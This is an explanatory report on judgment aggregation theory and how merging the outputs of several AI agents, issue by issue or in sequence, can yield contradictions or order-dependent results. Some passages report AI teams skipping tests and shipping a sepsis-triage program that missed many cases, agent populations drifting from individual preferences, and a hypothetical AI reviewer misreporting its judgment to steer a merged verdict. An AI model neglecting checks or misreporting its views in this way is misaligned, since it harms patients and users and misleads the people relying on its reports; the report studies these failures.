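# Can combining aligned AI agents step by step produce incoherent results?

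## What is combined, and what counts as incoherent

Judgment aggregation is the theory of how a group can combine its members' answers to connected questions into one set of answers. Its first cases came from courts and committees. The same problem arises when software merges the outputs of several AI agents, for instance when three language models review one piece of work or two models write a single text. Slavkovik (2016) points out in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that cooperating agents must jointly decide what to believe, which goal to pursue and how to divide the work. Even if each agent is sensible and consistent on its own, the merged result may contradict itself.

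Suppose three AI reviewers check a proposed change to a computer program. They all follow the rule that a change should be approved if and only if it works (p) and is safe (q). Reviewer A finds that the change works and is safe, so A approves it. Reviewer B finds that it works but is unsafe, and Reviewer C finds that it is safe but doesn't work, so both reject it.

| | Works (p) | Safe (q) | Approve |
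|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the reviewers has made a logical error. But if a system takes a majority vote on each question, its answers are that the change works, is safe and must not be accepted, a combination the rule forbids.

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) takes this pattern from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, who in 1986 described three judges deciding a breach-of-contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade an action and the defendant did it, and the judges split exactly as the reviewers do. If the court votes only on liability, which List calls the conclusion-based rule, the defendant wins. If the court votes on the two reasons and derives the verdict from them, which is the premise-based rule, the defendant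 loses. The reviewers' votes likewise reject the change under one rule and accept it under the other.

The example is an aggregation problem. The reviewers are the members, meaning the agents or models whose outputs the system combines. Each question is an issue. The approval rule is a constraint, meaning a link between issues that rules out some combinations of answers. It permits four of the eight possible rows of yes and no. Each member's row is a judgment set, meaning that member's answers to all the issues, and the bottom row is the group's judgment set. An aggregation rule turns the members' rows into the bottom row. In the strict sense, a group's output is incoherent when it violates a constraint that every member's output satisfies. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002) that majority voting is not the only aggregation rule that can produce incoherent output.

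Issues can also be quantities or choices among many options. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) count merging AI agents' inputs among the applications of the theory. They describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP. GDP is the product of the other two, and every expert multiplies correctly. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion. The averages are also inconsistent, since average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, while the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion.

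Members may also disagree about the constraint. One reviewer might hold that a change also needs documentation before anyone approves it. Dietrich and List therefore treat the choice of constraint as another issue for members to judge. Without a step like this, it would be unfair to fault the group for breaking a rule that only some members accept.

### Combining at each step or at the end

Step-level aggregation combines the outputs of a system's members at each issue, action or word before going on to the next. Whole-output aggregation lets every member finish, then combines their complete outputs or chooses among them.

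Dietrich and List draw the distinction for plurality voting, where the most common answer wins. The issuewise version picks the most common answer to each question. The global version picks the most common complete judgment set, so the result is always one that a member submitted, and it is consistent if the members are. But the global version can produce ties. The three reviewers submitted three different rows, which get one vote each. Any of these rows respects the approval rule, but A's lets the change in while B's and C's keep it out, so the tie-break decides whether the change goes in.

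Language models lend themselves to step-level aggregation because they write in steps. The unit is the token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score w for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns scores into probabilities. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, write it as

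P(i) = exp(w_i / T) / Σ_j exp(w_j / T)

where P(i) is the probability of token i and the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. T is the temperature. Near zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins; at higher values the less likely ones get more of a chance. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Two models can write one text together if software averages their next-token probability distributions, draws a token from the average, and adds it to the text that both models continue. Each model is then continuing an opening that it might never have written. In whole-output aggregation, each model instead writes its own complete text, and the software selects one at the end.

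### Four things called incoherence

The reviewers' bottom row is a logical contradiction, because a program change that works and is safe must pass a test that requires only those two things. The GDP figures are a numerical version of the same contradiction.

Probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other, even when each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose three forecasters know that exactly one of three faults caused an outage. Each gives 60% to a different fault and 20% to each of the other two, so each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100%. A system that takes the median for each fault gets 20% for all three, a total of 60%. If the system took bets at those odds, someone could buy a 20-cent ticket on each fault that pays a dollar if that fault caused the outage. The buyer would spend 60 cents on the three tickets and be certain to collect a dollar.

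A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest such profit, which can be calculated without knowing how the forecast events turned out. They found substantial incoherence in language models' forecasts of events constructed from stock returns, and more of it where the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the context could increase incoherence by an order of magnitude.

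People also call a text or a plan incoherent when no member of the group would have produced it whole. For example, three agents might each choose two of three patches to release. The first wants patches 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 2 and 3. Each patch gets two of the three votes, so a patch-by-patch majority vote releases all three, which no agent proposed. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that, likewise, in a referendum on three propositions, the winning combination of yes and no can be the one the fewest voters chose.

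It happens with real ballots. In a manuscript on the same paradox, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined the votes of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County on 28 propositions in November 1990, and found that nobody had voted for the combination that won. This is less surprising than it sounds, since 28 yes-or-no questions allow some 268 million combinations, so nearly all of them were bound to get no votes. Their result for three environmental bond measures on that ballot is more informative. Yes-no-yes won with the support of fewer than 6% of voters, while 26% had voted yes to all three and 25% no to all three. Picking the most popular complete ballot is not an obvious remedy when there are many issues, because the most popular ballot over all 28 propositions was to abstain on everything, at 1.75%.

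The last use of the word concerns order. The *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes sequential rules, which decide issues in a fixed order, with earlier decisions constraining later ones. These rules guarantee consistency, but they can be path dependent, meaning that the order can change the result. For example, the reviewers' system approves the change if it decides "works" and "safe" first, but rejects it if it decides approval first.

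These complaints are not equally serious. A contradiction, or a set of probabilities that cannot all hold, is a strict violation, because the group's answers cannot fit any way the world could be. A plan that nobody proposed is a weaker fault, since the plan may be possible and even good. Brams and his co-authors note that a winning combination with no direct votes may still be one that most voters prefer to the alternatives. Dependence on order is also a weaker fault, because each order gives a result that is consistent in itself, but it raises doubt about whether the members' views or merely the schedule decided the outcome.

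An unendorsed plan can become a strict violation once someone states the right constraint, even though the votes stay the same. If the three patches crash the program when installed together, and every agent chose only two for that reason, then releasing all three breaks a constraint that each agent's own choice respected. So it is hard to say whether a merged text or plan is strictly incoherent until someone has written down what it is supposed to satisfy.

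### Error, disagreement and bad conduct

A group can be coherent and wrong. For example, all three reviewers might approve a change that crashes the next day. Agreement gives little protection against error when the members tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven model families on judging how sentences relate in meaning, and found that the nine votes carried about as much information as two or three independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single judge.

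Where there are facts of the matter, incoherence does imply error. Answers that contradict each other cannot all be true, so the group has made at least one mistake, though the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the change in the table works and is safe, the group was wrong to reject it, but if it is unsafe, the majority was wrong to vote "yes" on safety.

Disagreement among the reviewers is necessary for the inconsistency in the table, but not sufficient. If consistent reviewers all give the same answers, the majority's answers will be consistent too. But if reviewer C had agreed with A on everything, the majority's answers would have been A's, and therefore consistent, even though B disagreed on safety and approval. List notes that majority voting on a single yes-or-no question can't produce an inconsistency, however divided the members are.

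Groups of AI agents can also behave badly without contradicting themselves. Flint and colleagues simulated groups of agents, all based on the same model, that met in pairs and scored points when both chose the same word out of two. Interaction could amplify a preference the agents started with, create one where they had started neutral, or reverse it. For example, single agents based on the Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A population that agrees on one word has not contradicted itself. The researchers call this collective misalignment, meaning only that the group's outcome differs from individual preferences, not that it conflicts with human values.

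In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Much of the gap between teams and single agents on this task was associated with diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover harm and try to fix it. The same behaviors explained the gap less clearly on a second task, a news recommender.

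A program that sends patients with sepsis home is dangerous but not necessarily inconsistent. The researchers had set a safety goal and a cost goal that no program could meet at once, so every program had to give up some of one for the other, and the teams gave up more safety.

### What "aligned" assumes

In this report, a member is aligned when its own complete output is consistent and acceptable to the people it serves. This is narrower than the usual meaning. Srinivasan and colleagues call their agents individually aligned because the developer has given the underlying model alignment training, and they use that model's behavior when working alone as the standard for the team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison across 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, and reject the expectation that a team will behave at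 least as ethically as one model.

Those results concern agents that act differently once they have a role in a team. In the sepsis task, each coder was responsible for one module, so no coder wrote a complete program to compare with the team's. The case of the three reviewers is cleaner because each has given a full set of answers that its users could accept, those answers stay fixed, and the fault arises only when the system combines them.

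Under this definition, an aligned member can still be mistaken about the facts, and two aligned members can disagree, pursue different goals or serve different people. Consistency is an assumption that current models do not always meet, as the guaranteed profits in Andrews and Sarkar show. Before blaming a contradiction on how a system combines its members, one needs to check that no member's own complete output already contained it.

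The definition also does not require each part of an acceptable output to be acceptable by itself. Reviewer B's report said that the change works but is unsafe, and B's users can rely on the report because it contains both statements. In the question-by-question vote, B's statement that the change works counts toward a majority for "works", but A and C outvote B's statement that it is unsafe.

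## Why voting issue by issue can contradict itself

The paradox in the court example first appears in a 1992 article by Kornhauser. Writers usually date the example to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article, but Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, points out that the article does not contain it. The breach-of-contract case became the standard illustration after Kornhauser and Sager published it together in 1993. The philosopher Philip Pettit, and then List and Pettit together in 2002, asked more generally whether a group can vote on every issue, both reasons and conclusion, and be sure that its answers are consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet had come close to this question in 1785, when he wrote that the propositions a majority chooses can form an "inconsistent system".

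The contradiction arises because each issue has a different majority. In the reviewers' case, A and B say that the change works, A and C say that it is safe, and B and C vote to reject it. Only A, one reviewer out of three, belongs to both majorities that favor the change. This is a problem for whoever has to act on the merged report, though some people conclude that nothing has gone wrong. One commenter on a forum post, *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, correctly objected that there is no such thing as "the" majority, since it is a different one every time.

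### The List–Pettit theorem

Perhaps majority voting is just the wrong rule. List and Pettit showed in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that the trouble goes much further, because no rule can meet these four conditions together:

- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every combination of judgment sets that members could submit, as long as each set is complete and consistent.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgment set is also complete and consistent, and it includes whatever follows logically from the answers in it.
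- **Anonymity.** If members swap judgment sets with each other, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem holds for any group of two or more members whose issues include two separate propositions p and q, the compound "p and q", and the negations of all three. In the proof, systematicity implies that the group's decision on a proposition can depend only on who supports it, and anonymity implies that it can depend only on how many do. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both.

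Now take a group with an odd number of members, n, which is at least three. Suppose that they judge as follows:

| Members | p | q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | yes | yes | no |
| One member | yes | no | yes |
| One member | no | yes | yes |
| Half of the rest | yes | yes | no |
| The other half | no | no | yes |

Every row is consistent, and every column has (n + 1)/2 supporters. With seven members, for example, p, q and "not both" have four supporters each. Because their support is equal, the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself by holding that p and q are each true but not both true. If it rejects them, it has to accept "p and q", since it must answer every question. This is also a contradiction, because p follows from "p and q" and the group has rejected p.

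In a group with an even number of members, a tie is enough to cause a problem. Suppose half accept p and half reject it. Then p and "not p" have equal support, so the group must either accept both, which is a contradiction, or reject both, which leaves the question unanswered.

The proof does not assume a majority vote, so changing the threshold does not help. Suppose a group of five requires two-thirds support for any answer. In the table, "not both" has three supporters and "both" has two, so neither reaches the threshold, and the group has no answer to a question it was supposed to settle. Ties do not cause the problem either, since the table has none.

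List and Pettit thought universal domain hard to contest and anonymity compelling, but admitted that systematicity is demanding. Mongin's *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation* (2008) gives an example that makes it look unreasonable as well. In a society of two people, the two disagree about whether to balance the budget, and the rule sides with the first. If they also disagree about legalizing marijuana, with the first in favor, systematicity requires the rule to side with the first again. Likewise, a system that followed its security reviewer over its style reviewer about a memory leak would also have to follow the security reviewer about variable names.

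### Why three linked answers are needed

Logicians call a set of statements minimal inconsistent if the statements cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The statements p, q and "not both p and q" form such a set. Under the reviewers' approval rule, so do "the change works", "the change is safe" and "reject the change".

When a group with an odd number of members takes majority votes on yes-or-no issues, the results cannot break a rule that links only two issues, such as "no change to the database without a backup", provided each member's own answers are consistent. If more than half of the members give one answer and more than half give another, at least one member gives both. That member is consistent, so the two answers are compatible. This holds however many rules of this type there are.

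Three majorities, however, need not have a member in common. One can therefore construct a contradiction from any minimal inconsistent set of three or more answers by picking three of them and dividing the members into three camps, each smaller than half of the group. Everyone in the first camp rejects the first of these answers and accepts the rest of the set, the second camp does the same with the second answer, and the third camp with the third. Each member is consistent, because the set becomes consistent when any one answer is dropped. Yet every answer has a majority, because fewer than half of the members reject it. The three reviewers are the smallest example, with C dropping "works", B dropping "safe" and A dropping "reject".

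Dietrich and List (2007), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, used a similar division into three camps to find out which rules remain possible without anonymity. If the issues contain a minimal inconsistent set of at least three statements and meet one further technical condition, only two kinds of rule satisfy universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity. One kind, called a dictatorship, always copies one fixed member's judgment set, and the other always gives the opposite of one fixed member's judgment set.

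The technical condition is needed because of a few unusual constraints. Suppose r is true if and only if exactly one of p and q is true. A group with an odd number of members will then always be consistent if it accepts exactly those propositions that an odd number of members accept. The rule is undesirable because one more vote in favor can turn a yes into a no, but it satisfies all four of List and Pettit's conditions for these issues.

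### The GDP example and six conditions

With quantities, the experts' GDP estimates make it possible to see exactly where the inconsistency comes from.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) | First two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
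| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Expert 3 has the middle estimate for output per worker and for the number of workers, but the lowest for GDP. This is possible because Expert 1 combines high output per worker with a small workforce and Expert 2 does the reverse. The median output per worker and the median workforce therefore come from Expert 3, but the median GDP comes from Expert 1. The averages are inconsistent for a related reason. Experts with higher estimates of output per worker tend to have lower estimates of the workforce, so the average of the three GDP estimates is about 74 billion euros less than average output per worker multiplied by the average workforce. The two figures would be equal only if the estimates of output per worker and workforce were uncorrelated.

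Any two of the three medians could be true together, but all three could not, so they are a minimal inconsistent set. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List call a problem non-simple if it has a minimal inconsistent set covering more than two issues. Many problems in which one quantity depends on two or more others are like this. (For averages, even two linked quantities can be too many. If three people estimate the side of a square at 1, 2 and 6 meters, the average side is 3 meters, but the average of their areas is almost 14 square meters.)

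Their Theorem 1 is that no aggregation rule for a non-simple problem can satisfy six conditions at once. Three are familiar: universality, which is List and Pettit's universal domain under another name, collective rationality and anonymity. The other three replace systematicity:

- **Pairwise neutrality.** Suppose the group splits into two camps, each of which backs one complete set of answers, and the first camp's set wins. If the two camps then exchange sets, the first camp's new set must win.
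- **Issuewise independence.** The group's answer on an issue depends only on the members' answers to that issue.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity.** If one member switches to the group's judgment set, the group's judgment set stays the same.

Unlike systematicity, these conditions do not require the same formula for every issue. A panel could take the median for each quantity and choose the equation that connects them by plurality vote, and the theorem would still apply.

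Different rules for merging the experts' estimates break different conditions. In the table below, the figures are in the same units as before.

| Rule | Output, workers, GDP | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each column | 106, 26, 2,900 | Collective rationality |
| Average of each column | 103, 30, 3,016 | Collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Lowest figure in each column | 87, 25, 2,756 | Collective rationality, pairwise neutrality |
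| Always Expert 1 | 116, 25, 2,900 | Anonymity |
| Most common complete set | Three-way tie | Issuewise independence |
| Medians of output and workers, then multiply | 106, 26, 2,756 | Issuewise independence |
| Geometric mean of each column | 102.3, 29.4, 3,004 | Reinforcement monotonicity |

The last row uses the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. The geometric mean of the products always equals the product of the geometric means, so this method satisfies the constraint (apart from rounding) even though it treats every column separately. An ordinary average would do the same if the third quantity were the sum of the first two. But which average works depends on the constraint. If the experts also had to estimate wages and profits that add up to GDP, the geometric mean would generally violate the sum constraint and the ordinary average would violate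 the product constraint.

Reinforcement monotonicity may not be worth keeping, because averages of every kind violate it. If half of a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15. If someone who said 10 then switches to the group's 15, the average rises. This doesn't seem like much of a fault, and Dietrich and List ask why anyone should rule out averaging because of it. They consider the first four conditions (universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality) hard to drop, and the other two more contestable.

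### Should the answer on one issue ignore the others?

Issuewise independence attracts the most criticism. If the panel wants to know GDP, the experts' views on productivity and employment are surely relevant, but the condition forbids the panel to use them. Mongin would expect a society to consider why people accept a proposition as well as whether they accept it, and their reasons often appear among their other judgments. If someone accepts "balance the budget or legalize marijuana", a society that records only this doesn't know which of the two that person wants.

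Mongin's remedy is to require independence only for basic propositions, those that do not break down into others on the list. The group could then take a majority vote on each basic proposition and derive the compound ones from the results. But this procedure can override a unanimous group. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. The first employee doubts that the device works, the second doubts that the danger is serious and the third cannot afford the loss, so all three vote against the sacrifice. But each of the three reasons has two votes out of three, so a group that votes on the reasons will give up the pay rise even though every member opposes doing so.

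If the group must also respect unanimous judgments, Mongin proved that dictatorship returns for sufficiently rich sets of issues, even when independence covers only the basic propositions. Three basic propositions together with "at least one of them is true" and "all of them are true" are enough. Mongin thinks unanimity is the condition at fault, because people can agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons, and such an agreement deserves less respect than it seems to. The employees' unanimous "no", for example, combines three different objections, each of which two of the three employees reject. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich, 2015) instead lets the group's judgment on a proposition depend on members' judgments on whatever propositions are relevant to it.

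The best argument for independence, as Mongin grants, is that it protects against manipulation. Suppose the three reviewers vote on "works" and "safe", and their system then applies the approval rule to the results. If everyone is honest, the system approves the change, which Reviewer B considers unsafe. B can't win the vote on safety, but can falsely claim that the change doesn't work. Then only A says that it works, and the system rejects the change, which B thinks is the right verdict. If the system took a separate majority vote on approval, B would gain nothing in that vote by lying about whether the change works.

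The same thing can happen with numbers. If the panel multiplies the median output by the median workforce, it estimates GDP at 2,756 billion euros, while Expert 1 believes it is 2,900 billion. If Expert 1 reports 27 million workers instead of 25 million, the median workforce rises from 26 to 27 million, and the panel's GDP estimate rises to 2,862 billion. However, the panel's workforce estimate is then further from what Expert 1 believes.

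Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group's answer on an issue can move that answer toward their own by misreporting. Their Theorem 2 shows that any non-manipulable rule that accepts every combination of consistent inputs must satisfy both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, the two most contestable conditions. Taking the median on each issue is non-manipulable, but averaging is manipulable even on a single issue, because a member who finds the average too low can raise it by reporting an exaggerated figure.

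*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains why independence and monotonicity together make truthful voting the best strategy on yes-or-no issues. Independence lets a would-be manipulator consider one proposition at a time. Monotonicity then makes it best for them to support each proposition they accept and oppose each one they don't.

By Theorem 3, which follows from the first two, every rule for a non-simple problem that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality can be manipulated in some situation. But a member will manipulate the rule only if they know roughly how the others will answer and care more about the result than about telling the truth.

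Manipulation is also harder to define here than in an election, where a ballot ranks the possible results. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) points out that a voter's opinions on the issues do not reveal which overall result the voter would prefer, and uses three definitions of manipulation. Reviewer B might care only about keeping the change out, or might equally want an accurate report, in which case lying about whether the change works would defeat B's purpose.

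Independence also has practical advantages. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) mentions that independent rules are easy to describe, calculate and justify to the public, and that a group may have to fix its voting method before it knows which issues will come up. It also mentions the counterargument that the impossibility theorems count against independence, because they show that it conflicts with consistency, the more natural requirement. I think this is hard to settle without knowing who the members are and what they want.

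### The link to Arrow's theorem

These results resemble a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He proved that only a dictatorship can work for all possible rankings, follow any unanimous preference, and rank two options by looking only at how people rank those two. A ranking can be treated as a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y". The judgments "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x" are then a minimal inconsistent set, and majorities can accept all three, which is Condorcet's voting paradox. In the paper on Arrow's theorem, Dietrich and List proved a general result about judgments that includes Arrow's theorem (for rankings without ties) as a special case. Their result assumes independence and unanimity instead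 of systematicity, but it requires tighter links between the issues. A chain of conditional implications must lead from any proposition to any other. Rankings have such links, but the simple set "p", "if p then q" and "q" does not. For that set, independence and unanimity alone do not force a dictatorship, though systematicity still leaves only a dictatorship or its reverse.

Links this tight can arise from a single proposition. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) studied groups that judge only what must or may be the case, never plain facts. They obtained dictatorship by repeatedly applying the operator "necessarily" to one proposition. In their model, each judgment amounts to a claim that the proposition holds throughout some stretch of positions on a ring, and the stretches overlap. If it holds from position 1 to 4 and from 4 to 7, it must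 also hold from 2 to 5. Accepting the first two claims and rejecting the third is therefore inconsistent, though any two of these three judgments are compatible. Overlaps of this kind connect all the claims around the ring. The theorem assumes unanimity and equal treatment of a claim and its denial in place of Arrow's conditions. A designer could easily overlook the connection because it isn't apparent from the wording of the claims.

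### Which conditions should a group of AI agents keep?

The theorems apply to software as much as to courts because they are about functions from inputs to outputs. But the reasons for wanting their conditions may not carry over to software. Slavkovik observes that the properties people want when artificial agents combine their judgments may differ from those they want in law or politics.

Collective rationality is worth keeping whenever a person or another program will use several of the answers together. If a system uses only the verdict, it can avoid the contradiction by taking a vote on the verdict alone.

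The case for universality is weaker for AI agents than for citizens. An election authority can't reject ballots because they combine into an inconsistent result, but software can check whether the merged answers are consistent and, if they aren't, run the agents again or call a human. This works as long as somebody outside the system handles the exceptions. If the system must always produce a result by itself, whatever it does when the answers are inconsistent is part of its aggregation rule, and the theorem applies to that rule as a whole.

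Anonymity among citizens is a matter of fairness, and it is hard to see why a copy of a language model would be entitled to an equal vote. There are also practical reasons against one vote per copy. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula for how many independent votes N correlated votes are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two votes. The measured correlations between samples from one model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, so five votes from one model are worth between 1.0 and 1.6 independent votes. A panel with three copies of one model and one copy each of two others satisfies anonymity, but if the three copies nearly always agree, that model determines nearly every outcome.

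Giving every member an equal vote can also make a group less accurate than its best member. *STRIVE* (2026), a benchmark on judging how plausible statements are, simulates majority votes among 11 configurations of AI judges. Among the five weaker configurations, the majority was right 33% of the time and the best single judge 47%. A majority vote among the six stronger ones also lowered accuracy, by about 9 points. So "dictatorship", though objectionable in politics, may just mean using the best model when the voters are AI agents. This requires knowing reliably in advance which model is best on the questions at hand, and it gives up whatever protection the others offer when that model fails. In *STRIVE*, all 11 configurations also got the same five of 30 items wrong, and no weighting of their votes would have helped with those.

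Dietrich and List describe pairwise neutrality as very plausible, but a safety check may have good reason to violate it. Suppose the reviewers' system answers "yes" to a question only if all three reviewers do. It then approves a change exactly when everyone finds that it works and is safe, so its answers always respect the approval rule. It also satisfies the other five conditions, but it is not even-handed, since two reviewers can block a change but cannot push one through. Users may want this if a bad change would do much more harm than a delay. However, the system's report can be misleading. In the original example, it would state that the change does not work and is not safe, though two of the three reviewers disagreed with each statement. Requiring unanimity for each "yes" also doesn't work for every constraint. If passing either of two tests were sufficient for approval, it could produce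 a contradiction again.

Whether to keep issuewise independence depends on what the members want. Several copies of a model that work for the same user have no obvious reason to misreport, so the argument from manipulation is weak for them. It is stronger if the agents represent different users, or if an outsider can plant text that changes one member's answers. Independence also limits the effect of mistakes, whatever the members' motives. If a reviewer wrongly reports that a change fails to run, a system that respects independence may get that answer wrong, but the mistake cannot affect its answers on other issues. Under a premise-based rule, the same mistake can change the verdict.

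The designer has less choice in step-level aggregation. If a system settles the first issue before its members have answered the later ones, it can't take those answers into account. It can still let the first decision restrict later decisions, which gives up independence only for the later issues.

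## Deciding in sequence makes the result depend on the order

Under a sequential rule, a group decides issues in a fixed order. The members vote on each issue unless the group's earlier answers already settle it, in which case the group records what follows from those answers, even if most members disagree. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) calls this a sequential quota rule, where the quota is the number of votes an answer needs to be accepted.

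The result is always consistent because the group starts with no answers and only adds answers that fit with or follow from those it has already accepted. This works even if the members' own views are inconsistent, but someone has to work out correctly at every step what the earlier answers imply.

### Three orders, three results

In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List describe three experts who judge claims about the year 2050. Claim p is that greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will exceed 650 parts per million, and claim q is that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. The experts also judge "if p then q", which in standard logic is false only when p is true and q is false.

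| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | no |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent. If the experts instead decide two of the claims by majority and derive the third from those two, the result depends on which claim they derive.

| Decided by vote | Derived | Result for p, "if p then q", q | Same as |
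|---|---|---|---|
| p, "if p then q" | q | yes, yes, yes | Expert 1 |
| p, q | "if p then q" | yes, no, no | Expert 2 |
| "if p then q", q | p | no, yes, no | Expert 3 |

In the top row, for example, the group has accepted p and "if p then q", so it must also accept q, although two of the three experts reject it. Swapping the order of the two claims put to a vote doesn't change the result, so the six possible orders give three results, each matching the complete view of one expert. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which expert the group will agree with, and every vote will be decided by a 2–1 majority.

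Sometimes the result matches no member's view. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt, in *Complexity of Sequential Rules in Judgment Aggregation*, worked out which results are possible in general. Every order produces a consistent set of majority answers to which no other majority answer can be added without contradiction, and some order produces each such set. The answers in the set determine the answers to the remaining issues. The experts' majority answers allow three such sets, because any two of the answers are compatible but all three are not.

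### When the order makes no difference

List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, traced path dependence to failures of rationality in the group or person deciding. List's 2002 working paper of the same title distinguishes two forms. In the strong form, the group accepts a claim if it considers the issues in one order and accepts the opposite if it considers them in another. This can happen if and only if the answers the group would give to each issue separately are inconsistent.

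The proof uses the fact that inconsistent answers always contain one consistent batch that implies some claim and another consistent batch that implies its negation. Whichever batch comes first determines whether the claim is accepted or rejected. For the three experts, one batch is p and "if p then q", which together imply q, and the other is the majority's "no" to q.

The order can reverse an answer exactly when voting on everything at once would produce a contradiction. The majorities still conflict, but the group may not notice because it never counts the votes on the last issue. List and Pettit's impossibility theorem shows that a group that must answer every question can't rule out such cases while keeping universal domain, anonymity and systematicity.

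In the weak form, the group accepts a claim under one order and leaves it without an answer under another. Suppose nine experts judge the same three claims and an answer needs seven votes. Five experts agree with Expert 1, two with Expert 2 and two with Expert 3. Then p and "if p then q" have seven supporters each, but q has only five. If q comes first, neither "yes" nor "no" gets seven votes, so the group leaves the question open. If q comes last, the group accepts it as a consequence of the other two claims, and no order leads the group to reject it.

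Dietrich and List found the exact condition that excludes the strong form. Let n be the number of members and m_a the number of votes that answer a needs. Then every minimal inconsistent set Z of answers must satisfy

Σ m_a > n(|Z| − 1)

where the sum runs over the answers in Z and |Z| is the number of answers in it. To see why, count rejections. Every consistent member rejects at least one answer in Z, which makes at least n rejections in total. But an answer that passes can have at most n − m_a rejections. If these maximums add up to less than n, the answers in Z cannot all pass.

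If the largest minimal inconsistent set has three answers and every answer needs the same number of votes, the threshold must be more than two-thirds of the members, which means at least seven votes in a group of nine. To exclude the weak form as well, the group would have to require unanimity, and then it would often have no answer when anyone disagreed.

Thresholds can also differ between issues. Dietrich and List found only one set of thresholds for p, "if p then q" and q that guarantees a complete and consistent result. The group accepts p only if everyone does, but accepts each of the other two if at least one member accepts it. With these thresholds, the order makes no difference, but the three experts would conclude that p is false and q is true, a combination none of them believes. Dietrich and List call this rule questionable.

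### Using the order to win

Dietrich and List also give an example in which the order has political consequences. The three members of a government must decide whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to accept the principle that action is right if and only if the country has such weapons. The first member says yes to all three. The second thinks there are no weapons but wants to act anyway, and so rejects the principle. The third accepts the principle, thinks there are no weapons and opposes action.

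If the government first votes on whether the country has the weapons and on the principle, it concludes that it should not act. If it first votes on whether to act and on the principle, it decides to act, and then has to conclude that the country has the weapons, although two of the three members believe it doesn't. A chair who wants action would start with the vote on whether to act.

Fixing the order in advance stops the chair from manipulating the result, but voters can still do so by lying about their views. Suppose the rules require the government to decide first whether the weapons exist. The second member can then pretend to agree with the first on everything. The government will find that the weapons exist and that they justify action, so the second member gets the action that honest voting would have prevented. Dietrich and List proved that, under mild conditions, a sequential quota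 rule is safe from this kind of lying exactly when its result does not depend on the order, so path dependence can matter even when the order is fixed.

Baumeister and colleagues showed that working out whether any order will secure a chosen answer on a single claim is, in the worst case and on standard assumptions, harder than NP-complete problems. The result holds even for two voters, so the difficulty comes from the logic that connects the issues. This difficulty might protect some groups from a chair who looks for a favorable order, but it does little for a small group, because with three claims anyone can try all six orders. Checking whether a complete set of answers is safe from the chair is much easier, because every order produces that set only if it matches the majority's answers.

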